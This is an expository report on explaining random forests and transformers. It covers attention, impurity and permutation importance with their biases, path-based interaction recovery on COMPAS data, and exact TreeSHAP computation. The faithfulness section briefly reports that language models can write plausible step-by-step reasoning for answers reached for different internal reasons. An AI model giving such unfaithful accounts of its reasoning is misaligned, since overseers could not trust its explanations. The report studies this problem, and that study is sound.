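# Explaining random forests and transformers from their internal structure

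## How forests and transformers compute, and what it means to explain them from inside

A machine-learning model is a function that a training procedure has fitted to data. It takes an input, such as a patient's test results or a sentence, and returns an output, such as a probability of heart disease or a guess at the next word. Random forests, which combine hundreds of decision trees, are a common choice for data in tables. Transformers are the neural networks behind language-model assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Both often predict well, but their predictions are hard to explain because a forest has too many trees for a person to read and a transformer has billions of unlabeled weights. Explanation methods are meant to show why a model made a prediction, and they differ in what information about the model they require.

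A model-agnostic method uses only inputs and outputs, so it works on any model. A model-specific method also uses the inner workings of one kind of model, so it works only on that kind. Pratesi and Guidotti, in *Model-Specific vs Model-Agnostic Explainers*, give the example of a method that relies on a distance between the trees of a forest. The method cannot explain a neural network, which has no trees. Some techniques, such as gradients, don't fit neatly into either group. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as each input number changes. It comes from inside the model, yet every differentiable model has one. That includes transformers but not forests, because a forest's output changes in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

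The methods someone can use to explain a model depend on their access to it. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish black-box access, where a user can only send inputs and study the outputs, from white-box access, where a user can also inspect the weights, activations (the intermediate results of the computation) and gradients, and train the model further. There are intermediate levels between the two. This report uses "query access" for black-box access and "internal access" for anything that exposes the structure, weights or intermediate results. Casper and colleagues class access to training data and documentation separately, as "outside-the-box" access, although a forest can itself contain some information about its training data, since tree software commonly stores how many training cases reached each node (the node's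 cover). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks black-box access as the weakest access to a trained model but still treats it as the indispensable minimum, because queries give concrete evidence about the system under audit. Someone with full internal access can also run queries, but how much better their explanations get is an open question.

### Growing a forest and predicting with it

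A decision tree is a flowchart of tests, each on a single feature, such as whether the maximum heart rate is below 120. A case starts at the top, follows the branch for each test result, and ends in a leaf, which holds the prediction. For each case, the tree uses only the features tested on that case's path.

Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, combined many such trees and made them differ by adding randomness in two places. Each tree gets its own training set, drawn with replacement from the original one, so some cases appear several times and about one-third do not appear at all. Then, at every node, the algorithm searches only a small random group of features for the best split.

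For classification, the best split is the one that reduces impurity the most. If a node holds a share p₀ of healthy patients and a share p₁ of ill ones, its Gini impurity is 2p₀p₁. Biau and Scornet (2015) explain in *A Random Forest Guided Tour* that this is the error rate from labelling each case at random in proportion to the classes in the node. Suppose a node holds ten patients, five ill and five healthy, so its impurity is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Splitting on chest pain during exercise sends four patients left, all healthy, and six right, of whom five are ill. The left group has impurity 0 and the right group 2 × 5/6 × 1/6 ≈ 0.28. Their average, weighted by group size, is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.28 ≈ 0.17, so the split reduces impurity by about 0.33. Splitting on age instead gives two groups of five, one with three healthy and two ill, the other the reverse. Each has impurity 0.48, so the split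 reduces impurity by only 0.02. The algorithm splits on exercise pain, unless the random draw at this node left that feature out, in which case it splits on age. For a numerical target, the algorithm uses variance instead of impurity.

Splitting continues until the nodes are small. In the usual settings given by Biau and Scornet, classification trees can split down to single cases, and each split considers about √p of the p features, chosen at random. For regression, splitting stops at nodes with fewer than five cases, and each split considers about p/3 features. The standard R package grows 500 trees by default.

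Weakening each tree on purpose can make a forest more accurate if it also makes the trees less correlated. Breiman proved that the error of a forest is at most ρ(1 − s²)/s², where ρ is the average correlation between trees and s is their strength, the average margin by which the vote for the right class exceeds the vote for its strongest rival. With a strength of 0.7, lowering the correlation from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers this bound from about 21% to about 10%. Breiman thought the bound was loose, but experiments also show that combining trees reduces error. On a letter-recognition task with 26 classes, the individual trees of a forest erred on 19.8% of cases and the forest as a whole on 3.5%. Combining trees also makes the model harder to explain, because a person can read one small tree but can't realistically read several hundred large ones.

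To predict, the forest sends the case down every tree and combines the results. For a number it takes the mean:

f(x) = (1/M) × [m₁(x) + m₂(x) + … + m_M(x)]

where M is the number of trees and each m is one tree's prediction. For a class, Breiman's forest lets each tree cast one vote. The widely used Python library scikit-learn does something else, as scikit-learn's *Ensembles* page documents: it averages the class probabilities that the trees give. The two rules can disagree. Suppose a patient lands in leaves where 90%, 40% and 40% of the training cases were ill. By vote the patient is healthy, two trees to one. By averaging, the probability of illness is 57%. (When every leaf is pure, the leaf shares are all 0 or 1 and the rules coincide.) An explanation of "the forest's prediction" therefore has to fix which output it explains, and the averaged score is the more convenient choice, because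 scores that add up correctly within each tree still add up after averaging over trees. Gradient boosting, the other common tree ensemble, adds its trees together, each one fitted to the errors of those before it.

### Hidden states, attention and the running sum

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state.

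Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. A small feed-forward network, often called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then processes every token separately. Neither part replaces the hidden state; each adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out what follows from this. After L layers, a token's hidden state is

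h_L = h₀ + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L)

with h₀ the vector from the input. The name for this running sum is the residual stream, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, are the usual reference for treating it as the shared channel that all components read from and write to. The formula is what makes it possible to say how much a single component contributed. It also simplifies: real transformers rescale the hidden states as they go, a step called layer normalisation. For a fixed input, Barez and colleagues argue, this step comes close to multiplying everything by a constant, so the picture of a sum survives.

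The attention part contains several heads that work side by side. Each head multiplies the hidden states by learned matrices to get three vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens it may draw on, turns the results into shares that sum to 1, and uses the shares to mix the values. In the notation of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V:

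Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Here d is the number of entries in each query or key vector, and softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results.

In this example, one head updates "film" using the three tokens "a", "dull" and "film". The query of "film" is (2, 0, 2, 0), and d is 4, so √d is 2. The value vectors have only two numbers each to keep the arithmetic short.

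| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | e to that power | Attention weight | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 0) |
| dull | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, −2) |
| film | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (2, 1) |

The head's output for "film" is 0.09 × (1, 0) + 0.67 × (0, −2) + 0.24 × (2, 1), or about (0.58, −1.09). Another learned matrix converts this to a vector as long as the hidden state, and the model adds that vector to the running sum for "film". From the next layer on, the hidden state at the position of "film" also contains some information from "dull".

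Dividing by √d changes the weights a good deal. Without it, the scores would be 0, 4 and 2, and "dull" would get 87% of the attention instead of 67%. Vaswani and colleagues point out that the dot product of two random vectors has variance d if their entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so vectors with more entries produce larger scores. They suspected that such scores push softmax to extremes where the gradients are tiny and training stalls.

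Each head in each layer produces one table of attention weights. The original transformer, built for translation, had six layers that read the source sentence and six that wrote the translation, with eight heads in every attention part. The writing layers had two attention parts each, one for the words already written and one for the source, which makes 144 heads in all. For a source sentence of 20 tokens, the 48 heads on the reading side produce 19,200 attention weights. Language models of the GPT type keep only the writing side, where a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Among more recent models, Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention and DeepSeek-V3 splits its MLPs into many "experts", so a method that analyzes one of these components may need adapting from one transformer to the next.

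After the last layer, the model compares the final hidden state with a learned vector for every possible output. Each comparison gives a score called a logit, and a final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Vaswani and colleagues inspected the attention weights and found heads that behaved in line with the grammar of the sentence. They suggested that attention could, as a side benefit, make models more interpretable. Since 2019, researchers have disputed whether an attention weight explains a prediction.

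### Attribution, ablation and what queries alone can do

Many explanations of a single prediction are attributions, which score how much each input contributed. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, give an example in which the average patient has a 10% risk and one patient has 15%. The five-point difference breaks down into +2 for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for medication. Such an attribution is local, because it concerns one case, whereas a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole population. In their random forest fitted to data from 1,189 heart patients, the type of chest pain and the slope of the ST segment (a stretch of the heart's electrical trace) both rank high in global importance. That ranking doesn't show whether either feature raises or lowers the risk predicted for a particular patient. For one patient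 picked at random, the type of chest pain lowered the predicted risk by 0.15 and the ST slope raised it by 0.14.

The most direct way to get local scores is ablation, which means removing or blanking something and seeing how the output changes. Leave-one-out does this for one input at a time. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define the score of token i as the logit with the full input minus the logit with token i replaced by a stand-in for "absent". Suppose a classifier gives "a dull, tedious film" a logit of 2.3 for "negative review". Without "dull" the logit is 2.1, and without "tedious" it is 2.0, so the two words get scores of 0.2 and 0.3. With both words gone, the logit falls to 0.3. Either word alone keeps the logit high, so leave-one-out makes both look unimportant. Ablating part of the model, such as one attention head, requires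 internal access, while ablating inputs requires only query access.

The stand-in is also a choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists three common options for tabular data: a fixed reference value, values drawn from a reference population regardless of the patient's other features, or values drawn from patients who share those other features. The second and third agree only when the features are independent, and features in medical records rarely are.

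LIME and KernelSHAP are the standard methods for someone who has only query access. Both make many variants of the input with some features altered or switched off, run the model on each, and fit a weighted linear regression to the outputs, whose coefficients are the attributions. LIME gives more weight to variants near the original, and the user decides what counts as near. KernelSHAP sets the weights with a formula that makes the regression recover Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all orders in which the features could be revealed. To compute these values exactly, KernelSHAP would need every subset of the features, which is 2,048 subsets for the 11 features of the heart data and over a million for a sentence of 20 tokens, so in practice it samples subsets and returns an estimate.

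### Faithfulness and plausibility

Different explanation methods often give different answers for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5. Settling such conflicts by picking the explanation that makes sense would be a mistake, because plausibility (how convincing an explanation looks to people) is different from faithfulness (how well it matches what the model relied on).

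Language models can give explanations that are plausible but not faithful. Asked to reason step by step, a model can write a sound-looking argument for an answer it reached, as Madsen and colleagues put it, "for entirely different internal reasons". Nothing in standard training ties the written steps to the computation. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Padmanabhan and colleagues recall a medical risk model that had learned that patients with asthma have a lower risk of complications, because such patients had received especially aggressive care in the training data. An attribution that credits asthma with lowering the risk would seem absurd to a doctor, but it would accurately describe the model, and the doctor would need to see it before trusting the model with an asthmatic patient.

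Most definitions of faithfulness are about as loose as the one above. In August 2026 Madsen and colleagues proposed a stricter one with two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement requires the scores to predict, to within a stated tolerance, what happens under a stated family of interventions, such as masking tokens. Validity requires that the model's training prepared it for those interventions. If a model was never trained on inputs with blanks, its response to a blank shows how it extrapolates and may reveal little about the role of the missing word.

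By the agreement condition, the leave-one-out scores for the film review are perfectly faithful when one word is removed at a time, because they are the measured effects of those removals. They fail badly when both adjectives are removed. Adding the two adjectives' scores gives a predicted logit drop of 0.5, but the actual drop is 2.0. So it makes little sense to call an attribution faithful without specifying which interventions it is faithful to.

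Validity is the more contestable condition. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, a company that trains language models on masked text so that blanks are familiar inputs, and their definition requires a property that their own models have by design. They grant that methods applied to an ordinary model can succeed, but object that nothing guarantees it. The concern behind the condition also applies to forests. Copying one patient's maximum heart rate into another patient's record may produce an 80-year-old with a heart rate of 200. The forest will still return a probability, using leaves that no such patient reached in training.

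## Feature importance from a forest's splits

While growing a forest, the training algorithm computes how much each split reduces impurity. Summing these reductions for each feature gives a global importance score with almost no extra computation. This score is called the mean decrease in impurity (MDI), or Gini importance when the Gini index measures the impurity. A second standard score, permutation importance, measures how much shuffling one feature's values increases the error. Breiman proposed both scores, and researchers in fields such as genetics use them to choose which variables to study further.

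### Adding up the impurity decreases

If a split at node t sends some cases left and the rest right, the decrease in impurity is

Δ(t) = i(t) − (n_left/n_t) × i(left) − (n_right/n_t) × i(right)

where i is the impurity of a node and n_t is its cover. As Biau and Scornet define it, the MDI of a feature adds up these decreases over all nodes that split on the feature, weights each by the share of training cases that reach the node, and averages over the M trees:

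MDI(feature) = (1/M) × Σ over trees × Σ over nodes splitting on the feature of (n_t/n) × Δ(t)

Suppose 100 patients reach the top of a tree, 50 healthy and 50 ill, so the Gini impurity is 0.5. A split on maximum heart rate sends 40 healthy and 10 ill patients one way and 10 healthy and 40 ill the other. Each new node has impurity 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so the decrease is 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18. All the patients pass through the top node, so its weight is 1 and the split adds 0.18 to heart rate's importance in this tree.

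Splits further down the tree count for less because fewer patients reach them. Say the tree divides the mostly healthy node by exercise pain, into 30 healthy patients and a group of 10 healthy and 10 ill. The impurity falls from 0.32 to 0.20, and half the patients reach this node, so the split adds 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06 to exercise pain's score. The tree then divides the mostly ill node by heart rate again, at a different threshold, into 25 ill patients and a group of 10 healthy and 15 ill. This adds 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04 to heart rate's score. In this tree, heart rate scores 0.22 and exercise pain 0.06. If a second tree gives them 0.14 and 0.12, their MDIs, averaged over both trees, are 0.18 and 0.09.

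The two scores in the first tree add up to 0.28, which is exactly the impurity at the top (0.5) minus the average impurity left in the leaves (0.22). The scores in any tree add up to this difference. For regression, where variance replaces the Gini index, Scornet (2020) points out in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* that the scores add up to the variance the tree explains in its training data. MDI therefore divides the tree's fit to its training data among the features. The tree may fit those data much better than it predicts new cases.

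### Shuffling a feature

Permutation importance uses each tree's out-of-bag cases, the roughly 37% of training cases left out of that tree's random draw. In a forest of 500 trees, each case is out of bag for about 185 of them. Oh (2026) notes in *Truncated Out-of-Bag Probability Gain* that those trees' predictions for the case behave like predictions on new data.

To measure the importance of maximum heart rate, the software runs each tree's out-of-bag cases down the tree and records the error. It then shuffles only the heart rates among those cases, runs them again, and records the new error. The importance is the average increase in error across the trees. If the average error rate rises from 15% to 24%, the importance is nine percentage points.

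Shuffling requires only query access and a set of cases with known outcomes, so it works on any model. Using out-of-bag cases also requires the predictions of individual trees and a list of the cases each tree was trained on. Someone without these can use a separate test set. MDI can't be computed from queries and a test set, because it depends on the splits and on the mix of training cases in every node.

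### Features with many possible splits

A feature can have a high MDI without predicting anything. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, simulated 120 cases with a yes-or-no outcome and five features, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In one experiment the outcome was a coin flip, so all five features should have scored the same. Over 1,000 runs, MDI was strongly biased towards the continuous feature and the features with many categories. In another experiment the two-category feature did affect the outcome; in the strongest version, the chance of a "yes" was 30% in one category and 70% in the other. Its average MDI was only slightly higher than in the coin-flip experiment, and did not distinguish it from the four useless features.

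The main cause is that the algorithm tries every possible split of a feature and keeps the best. A feature with two unordered categories has one possible split. Four categories give seven, ten give 511, and twenty give 524,287. The more splits the algorithm tries, the more likely one of them is to separate the training cases well by luck.

Growing trees to full depth makes this worse. If every leaf is pure, the scores add up to all the impurity at the root. For a coin-flip outcome that is about 0.5, and the algorithm credits all of it to features unrelated to the outcome. Scornet derives the same result for regression with large samples, showing that the scores in fully grown trees add up to the variance due to the features plus the variance of the noise. If the features account for a variance of 1 and the noise for 3, three-quarters of the total importance is noise. Scornet concludes that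 nobody should compute MDI from fully grown trees, though classification forests often use them.

Permutation importance is more reliable, because a split that worked by chance on the training data doesn't improve predictions for new cases. In the coin-flip experiment, its average was close to zero for every feature. But it varied more from run to run for features with many categories, so a useless feature could rank highest in any single run. The table shows how often the informative feature had the highest permutation importance, first with a standard forest and then with the alternative that Strobl and colleagues recommend.

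| Chance of "yes" in the two categories | Standard forest | Recommended alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19% | 37% |
| 40% and 60% | 41% | 73% |
| 35% and 65% | 70% | 94% |
| 30% and 70% | 93% | 99% |

With the weakest effect, the standard forest did no better than picking one of the five features at random. The alternative forest chooses the feature for each split with a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories, and it trains each tree on 63.2% of the cases, drawn without replacement. Drawing with replacement would duplicate some cases and drop others, which exaggerates chance associations. This exaggeration is also larger for features with more categories.

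### What the impurity score estimates

Under ideal conditions, MDI has a precise meaning. Louppe, Wehenkel and colleagues, in *Understanding variable importances in forests of randomized trees*, worked it out for categorical features, unlimited data and an unlimited number of trees that pick the feature for each split completely at random. They measured impurity by entropy, the uncertainty about the outcome in bits. Each node splits into one branch per category, and the trees keep growing until every path has used all p features. The importance of a feature X for an outcome Y is then

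Imp(X) = Σ from k = 0 to p − 1 of [1/(C(p,k) × (p − k))] × Σ over sets B of k other features of I(X; Y | B)

Here C(p,k) is the number of ways to choose k features from p, and I(X; Y | B) is how much learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y when the features in B are already known. The formula averages this reduction over all the orders in which a tree could use the features. Its weights are those of the Shapley value, a connection that *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (2021) develops. With two features it becomes

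Imp(X₁) = ½ I(X₁; Y) + ½ I(X₁; Y | X₂)

Suppose the outcome is "yes" exactly when two coin-flip features differ. Either feature alone gives no information about the outcome, but once one is known, the other determines the outcome and so provides one bit. Each feature scores ½, so MDI reflects an interaction that testing features one at a time would miss. Louppe and colleagues also proved that a feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant, and that adding irrelevant features doesn't change the other scores.

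Real forests lose these guarantees because they choose the best of several features at each node. Louppe and colleagues show the effect on a seven-segment display of the digits 0 to 9. The total importance is always 3.32 bits, the information needed to identify one of ten digits. When the trees choose features at random, the most informative segment scores 0.66 and the least informative 0.23. When they choose the best of all seven at every node, these scores become 0.84 and 0.12, and some segments in the middle of the ranking change places.

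Scornet proved that, for regression with the trees that Breiman's forests use, the MDI of each feature approaches the variance that the feature contributes to the outcome as the data grow. The proof assumes that the features are independent and uniformly distributed, that their effects add up, and that the trees stop splitting while each leaf still holds many cases. In a linear model with features between 0 and 1, a coefficient α gives an MDI of α²/12, so doubling the coefficient quadruples the importance. Permutation importance with squared error approaches twice the MDI value, so the two scores rank features identically under these assumptions.

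Importance scores can be unreliable if either assumption about the features fails. Scornet found that when features' effects multiply instead of adding, two equally valid trees can give the same feature different scores. The feature a tree splits on second may even score higher than the one it splits on first.

### How correlated features share or lose credit

Correlation between features also makes the credit arbitrary. In an example from Louppe and colleagues, one feature determines the outcome perfectly and another is a slightly noisy copy of it. If each split uses a randomly chosen feature, each gets about half the credit. If each split uses the better of the two, the original gets all the credit, because splitting on it leaves no uncertainty for the copy to reduce. The copy then looks irrelevant, although it would predict the outcome almost as well on its own.

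If we add a useless third feature and let each node choose the better of two features drawn at random, the first node in a third of the trees has to choose between the copy and the useless feature, and it picks the copy. The copy's share of the importance rises from zero to about a third, even though its relation to the outcome hasn't changed.

Scornet gives an example in which two features are equally important by construction. The outcome is their sum, plus a third, independent feature and some noise. The first two have a correlation of 0.75. In a tree that splits on the first feature early, the first scores 0.271 and the second 0.021. The scores are reversed in a tree that starts with the second feature. The two scores always add up to 0.292, which is more than the 0.167 they would total if the features were independent, because positively correlated effects reinforce each other. Trees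 are also more likely to split on such features early. The third feature would need a coefficient more than twice as large as theirs to be chosen at the top of the tree.

Averaging over many trees reduces the effect of chance in which feature each tree happens to use first. Stable importances require more trees than accurate predictions do, since swapping one near-identical feature for another hardly affects the prediction but shifts all the importance from one to the other. Porvatov, Dukhovny and Lange (2026), in *How Many Trees in a Random Forest?*, recommend tuning the forest for accuracy first and then adding trees until the importances settle. They quote Breiman and Cutler's remark about sometimes growing 5,000 trees for this purpose. Even when the importances are stable, they still depend on how many features each node may choose from.

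### Why shuffling correlated features misleads

Correlation causes a different problem for permutation importance, which can rank correlated features too high. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) tested it on data from a linear model with ten features. Five had a coefficient of 1, and the others ranged from 0 to 1.5. When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for forests, neural networks and linear regression. When two of the features with coefficient 1 had a correlation of 0.9, the ranking stayed correct for linear regression. For forests and neural networks, the correlated pair ranked above the other features with coefficient 1, and frequently above one with a coefficient of 1.2.

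Their explanation is that shuffling forces the model to extrapolate. Take an outcome that equals x₁ plus a little noise, and a feature x₂ that has no effect but closely follows x₁. In a case where both features are 0.1, shuffling might change x₂ to 0.9. The training data contain almost no cases with a low x₁ and a high x₂, so any leaf that covers this combination must extend to a region with more cases. In some trees, it extends to cases where both features are low, and the prediction is about 0.1, which is right. Other trees split on x₂ here because it is a good stand-in for x₁. Their leaves extend to cases where both features are high, so they predict about 0.9. If 30% of the trees do this, the forest predicts 0.34 instead of 0.1. The error goes up, which makes x₂ look important even though it has no effect.

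The score correctly shows that the forest's output depends on x₂ in that region, but it is misleading because real cases hardly ever fall there. This concern motivates the validity condition for faithfulness.

The size of the error depends on the model and the data. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the ten-feature test and again found that the forest's scores for the correlated pair were too high. On the Boston Housing data, with 506 records and 13 features, their forest was barely affected. But in a linear regression with interaction terms, the share of land zoned for large lots had an importance of about 220 under ordinary shuffling and 0.72 when they restricted the shuffle to realistic combinations. A forest has some protection because it predicts averages of training outcomes, so its predictions can't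 leave the range of those outcomes, however strange the input.

### Corrections and what they change

The simplest way to correct MDI's bias towards features with many possible splits is to use cases that the tree wasn't grown on, as Zhou and Hooker did. A split that only fitted noise doesn't tend to separate new cases by outcome, so their version averages zero for features unrelated to the outcome. In *The revival of the Gini importance?*, Nembrini, König and Wright (2018) developed another version that removes the bias due to the number of categories and takes almost as little time to compute as ordinary MDI.

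A feature's MDI in a tree equals the variance explained by a linear regression whose inputs are the tree's splits on that feature. MDI+, a broader revision, replaces this regression with a regularised one, which penalises large coefficients, and scores it on held-out cases. Liang and colleagues (2025) have since extended MDI+ to individual predictions.

For correlated features, *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) proposed shuffling a feature conditionally on the others. This swaps a patient's heart rate only with those of similar patients, so no 80-year-old would end up with a heart rate of 200. Borgonovo and colleagues do this by converting all features to a normal scale, predicting each from the others, and shuffling only the prediction errors. Another approach is to drop or shuffle the feature and then train a new forest, which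 never has to predict for unrealistic cases. Hooker and Mentch found that these methods rank features similarly. All of them take more computation than plain shuffling, since they require either a new model or an estimate of how the features depend on each other.

The choice of importance measure can change practical conclusions. Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bike rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation importance but low when they shuffled it and retrained the forest. Someone selecting features by the ordinary score might have kept temperature and dropped the year.

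Conditional scores measure only what a feature adds to the others. In the ten-feature test, each of the correlated features therefore has a true conditional importance of 0.033, compared with 0.167 when they are independent, although its coefficient is 1 in both cases. Two near-duplicates can both score close to zero even if the model would fail without the pair. Hooker and Mentch suggest removing such features together and retraining.

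According to *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, whether the higher unconditional score is a bias depends on how it is used. In genetics, a group of correlated markers that all score high may help locate the variant responsible. The conditional score would be more useful to a doctor choosing between two overlapping tests.

### Interactions along decision paths

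All these scores are global, and none shows which features work together in a particular case. The paths a case takes through the trees contain some of that information. *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest* (Vuk, Ihlo and Behr, 2026) presents LocalLSSFind, a method for extracting it, and proves when the method works.

They assume that the expected outcome is a constant plus a sum of terms that switch on when certain thresholds are met:

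E(Y | X) = β₀ + Σ βⱼ × [1 if every condition in set j holds, otherwise 0]

A set might contain the conditions "age below 30" and "more than three prior offences". The two together form an interaction, and the direction of each condition is its sign. An interaction is relevant to a person if all its conditions hold for that person. (A condition that forms a set by itself is an exception: whichever side of the threshold the person is on counts as relevant.)

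The method looks for combinations of signed features that keep appearing on the same path. It ignores splits that reduce impurity by less than a small cut-off, which removes much of the noise deep in the trees. For each combination it then computes two frequencies:

- The global frequency is the chance of finding the combination on a path chosen by flipping a coin at every node of a random tree. If every tree uses both features of a pair wherever they matter, the coin flips lead the right way at both splits a quarter of the time, so the method multiplies the frequency by four. For a combination of s features it multiplies by 2ˢ.
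- The local frequency is the share of trees in which the person's own path contains the combination.

The method reports a combination if both numbers are close to 1 and no smaller combination passes the global test. Vuk and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.99, so a combination has to appear on the person's path in at least 495 of 500 trees.

They prove that, as the data grow and with small enough tolerances, the method returns exactly the interactions relevant to the person, up to a chosen size. The proof assumes that the features are independent and uniformly distributed, that the outcome is bounded, and that no feature appears in more than one interaction. It also requires the number of relevant features to stay fixed, each node to choose from a fixed proportion of the features, and every tree to train on the full dataset. The usual √p rule for classification doesn't keep that proportion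 fixed, and a standard forest doesn't train every tree on the full dataset.

The simulations were an easier test, with 20 features, one or two interactions of two to four features, and 1,000 or 10,000 training cases. Local frequencies were often close to 1 for interactions relevant to the test case and mostly close to 0 for the rest. The separation was weaker with two interactions than with one. Interactions of four features were hard to find, because few training cases share such a long stretch of path with the test case. For these interactions, global frequency alone sometimes gave a better ranking than global and local frequency combined.

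Vuk and colleagues also compared their method with TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values for trees, and found that TreeSHAP didn't distinguish the relevant interactions from the others. This is partly because Shapley values define relevance differently from the assumed data model. Suppose the outcome is 1 when two conditions both hold, as they do in half of all cases, and 0 otherwise. For a person who meets neither condition, the prediction is 0 and the average is 0.5. Shapley values must divide that difference between the two features, whereas under the assumed model the interaction is irrelevant to this person. The comparison therefore shows that TreeSHAP doesn't recover the terms of this data model, but not which method better explains the forest's prediction.

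Their real-data example uses 3,373 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The forest predicts whether COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool, rated a defendant as a high risk for violent reoffending. By ordinary MDI, the number of prior offences (203) and age (197) scored far higher than ethnicity (40), type of charge (9) and gender (8). The last three have only two values each, so split-point bias could have explained the gap, but Zhou and Hooker's correction made little difference.

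The forest gave two of the defendants the same 84% probability of a high rating. One was a 23-year-old white man with four prior offences, and the other was a 35-year-old Black woman with thirteen. For the man, the combination of young age and many prior offences had a high local score. For the woman, no combination of age and prior offences stood out, and the number of prior offences seemed to be enough by itself. These explanations are plausible, but they can't be checked because nobody knows the true interactions in these data. The proof also requires age and prior offences to be independent, which is unlikely, and Vuk and colleagues expect the method to get worse as correlations grow.

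## Exact Shapley values from the structure of trees

MDI and permutation importance describe a forest as a whole. To explain a single prediction, the usual choice is the Shapley value, a feature's average effect over all orders of revealing the features. KernelSHAP can usually only estimate it, but for trees an algorithm can compute it exactly from the splits, the leaves and the cover of each node. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, describe the first fast algorithm of this kind, TreeSHAP. (SHAP stands for "Shapley additive explanations".)

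### The formula and its cost

Let v(S) be the model's average output when only the features in the set S are known. With M features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The last bracket is the change in output when feature i is added to S. The fraction before it is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

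Lundberg and colleagues justify the formula by three properties. The scores add up to the prediction minus the average output v(∅), a property they call local accuracy. A feature that never changes v gets a score of zero. If the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same for every set S, the feature's score can't fall, a property they call consistency. Shapley values are the only scores that always have all three properties.

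The sum covers every subset of the other features. One model in Lundberg and colleagues' paper predicts kidney failure from 333 features, which have about 10¹⁰⁰ subsets. Someone who knows nothing about a model's structure can't safely skip any subset, because the model might respond to one combination in a way that no other reveals. Sampling subsets gives an estimate that changes from run to run.

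### Filling in unknown features

A tree can't process a case with a blank in it, so v(S) also depends on how the method fills in the unknown features. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, list three common ways:

- Baseline SHAP gives each unknown feature one fixed value.
- Background SHAP copies the unknown features from each case in a reference dataset, runs the model on every resulting combination, and averages the outputs.
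- Path-dependent SHAP uses the cover. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that the case would take. At a split on an unknown feature, it goes down both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by its share of the training cases.

Path-dependent SHAP needs internal access to the model but no reference data. Background SHAP could in principle be computed by querying the model, and internal access only makes this faster.

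Consider a tree with two yes-or-no features, A and B, that outputs 10 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. It splits on A first and then, for cases with A = 1, on B. Each split sends half of its training cases each way. The case to explain has A = 1 and B = 1, so the prediction is 10. Path-dependent SHAP uses four subset values:

- With nothing known, half of the weight goes to the branch with A = 1, and half of that reaches the leaf with value 10. The average output is 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5.
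- With only A known, all the weight goes to the branch with A = 1 and then divides equally between 10 and 0, which gives 5.
- With only B known, half of the weight goes to the branch with A = 0, where the output is 0. The other half goes to the branch with A = 1 and on to the leaf with value 10, because B = 1. The average is again 5.
- With both known, the output is 10.

If A comes first, it raises the output from 2.5 to 5, and B then raises it from 5 to 10. A gets 2.5 and B gets 5. If B comes first, B gets 2.5 and A gets 5. Averaging the two orders gives each feature 3.75, and the two scores add up to 7.5, the difference between the prediction of 10 and the average of 2.5.

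### Why one path isn't enough

An older, unpublished heuristic by Saabas uses only the path that the case takes. It assigns the change in average output at each split to the feature used there. Along the path in the example, the average goes from 2.5 to 5 to 10, so A gets 2.5 and B gets 5. These amounts correspond to a single order of the features, the order in which the tree splits on them.

The Saabas method's bias towards deeper splits grows with the depth of the tree. If a tree outputs 10 only when four features are all 1, and each split halves the data, the Saabas scores for an input with all four features at 1 are 0.625, 1.25, 2.5 and 5 from top to bottom. Each feature's Shapley value is 2.34. Lundberg and colleagues find this bias especially troubling because training tends to split on the most important features first, and the Saabas method gives these the least credit.

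The heuristic also violates consistency. Suppose the tree with two features adds 2 to its output whenever B = 1. B now has the larger effect, so the training algorithm would split on it first. Along the new path, the average output goes from 3.5 to 7 to 12. B's Saabas score falls from 5 to 3.5, although the model now depends on B more. B's Shapley value rises from 3.75 to 4.75.

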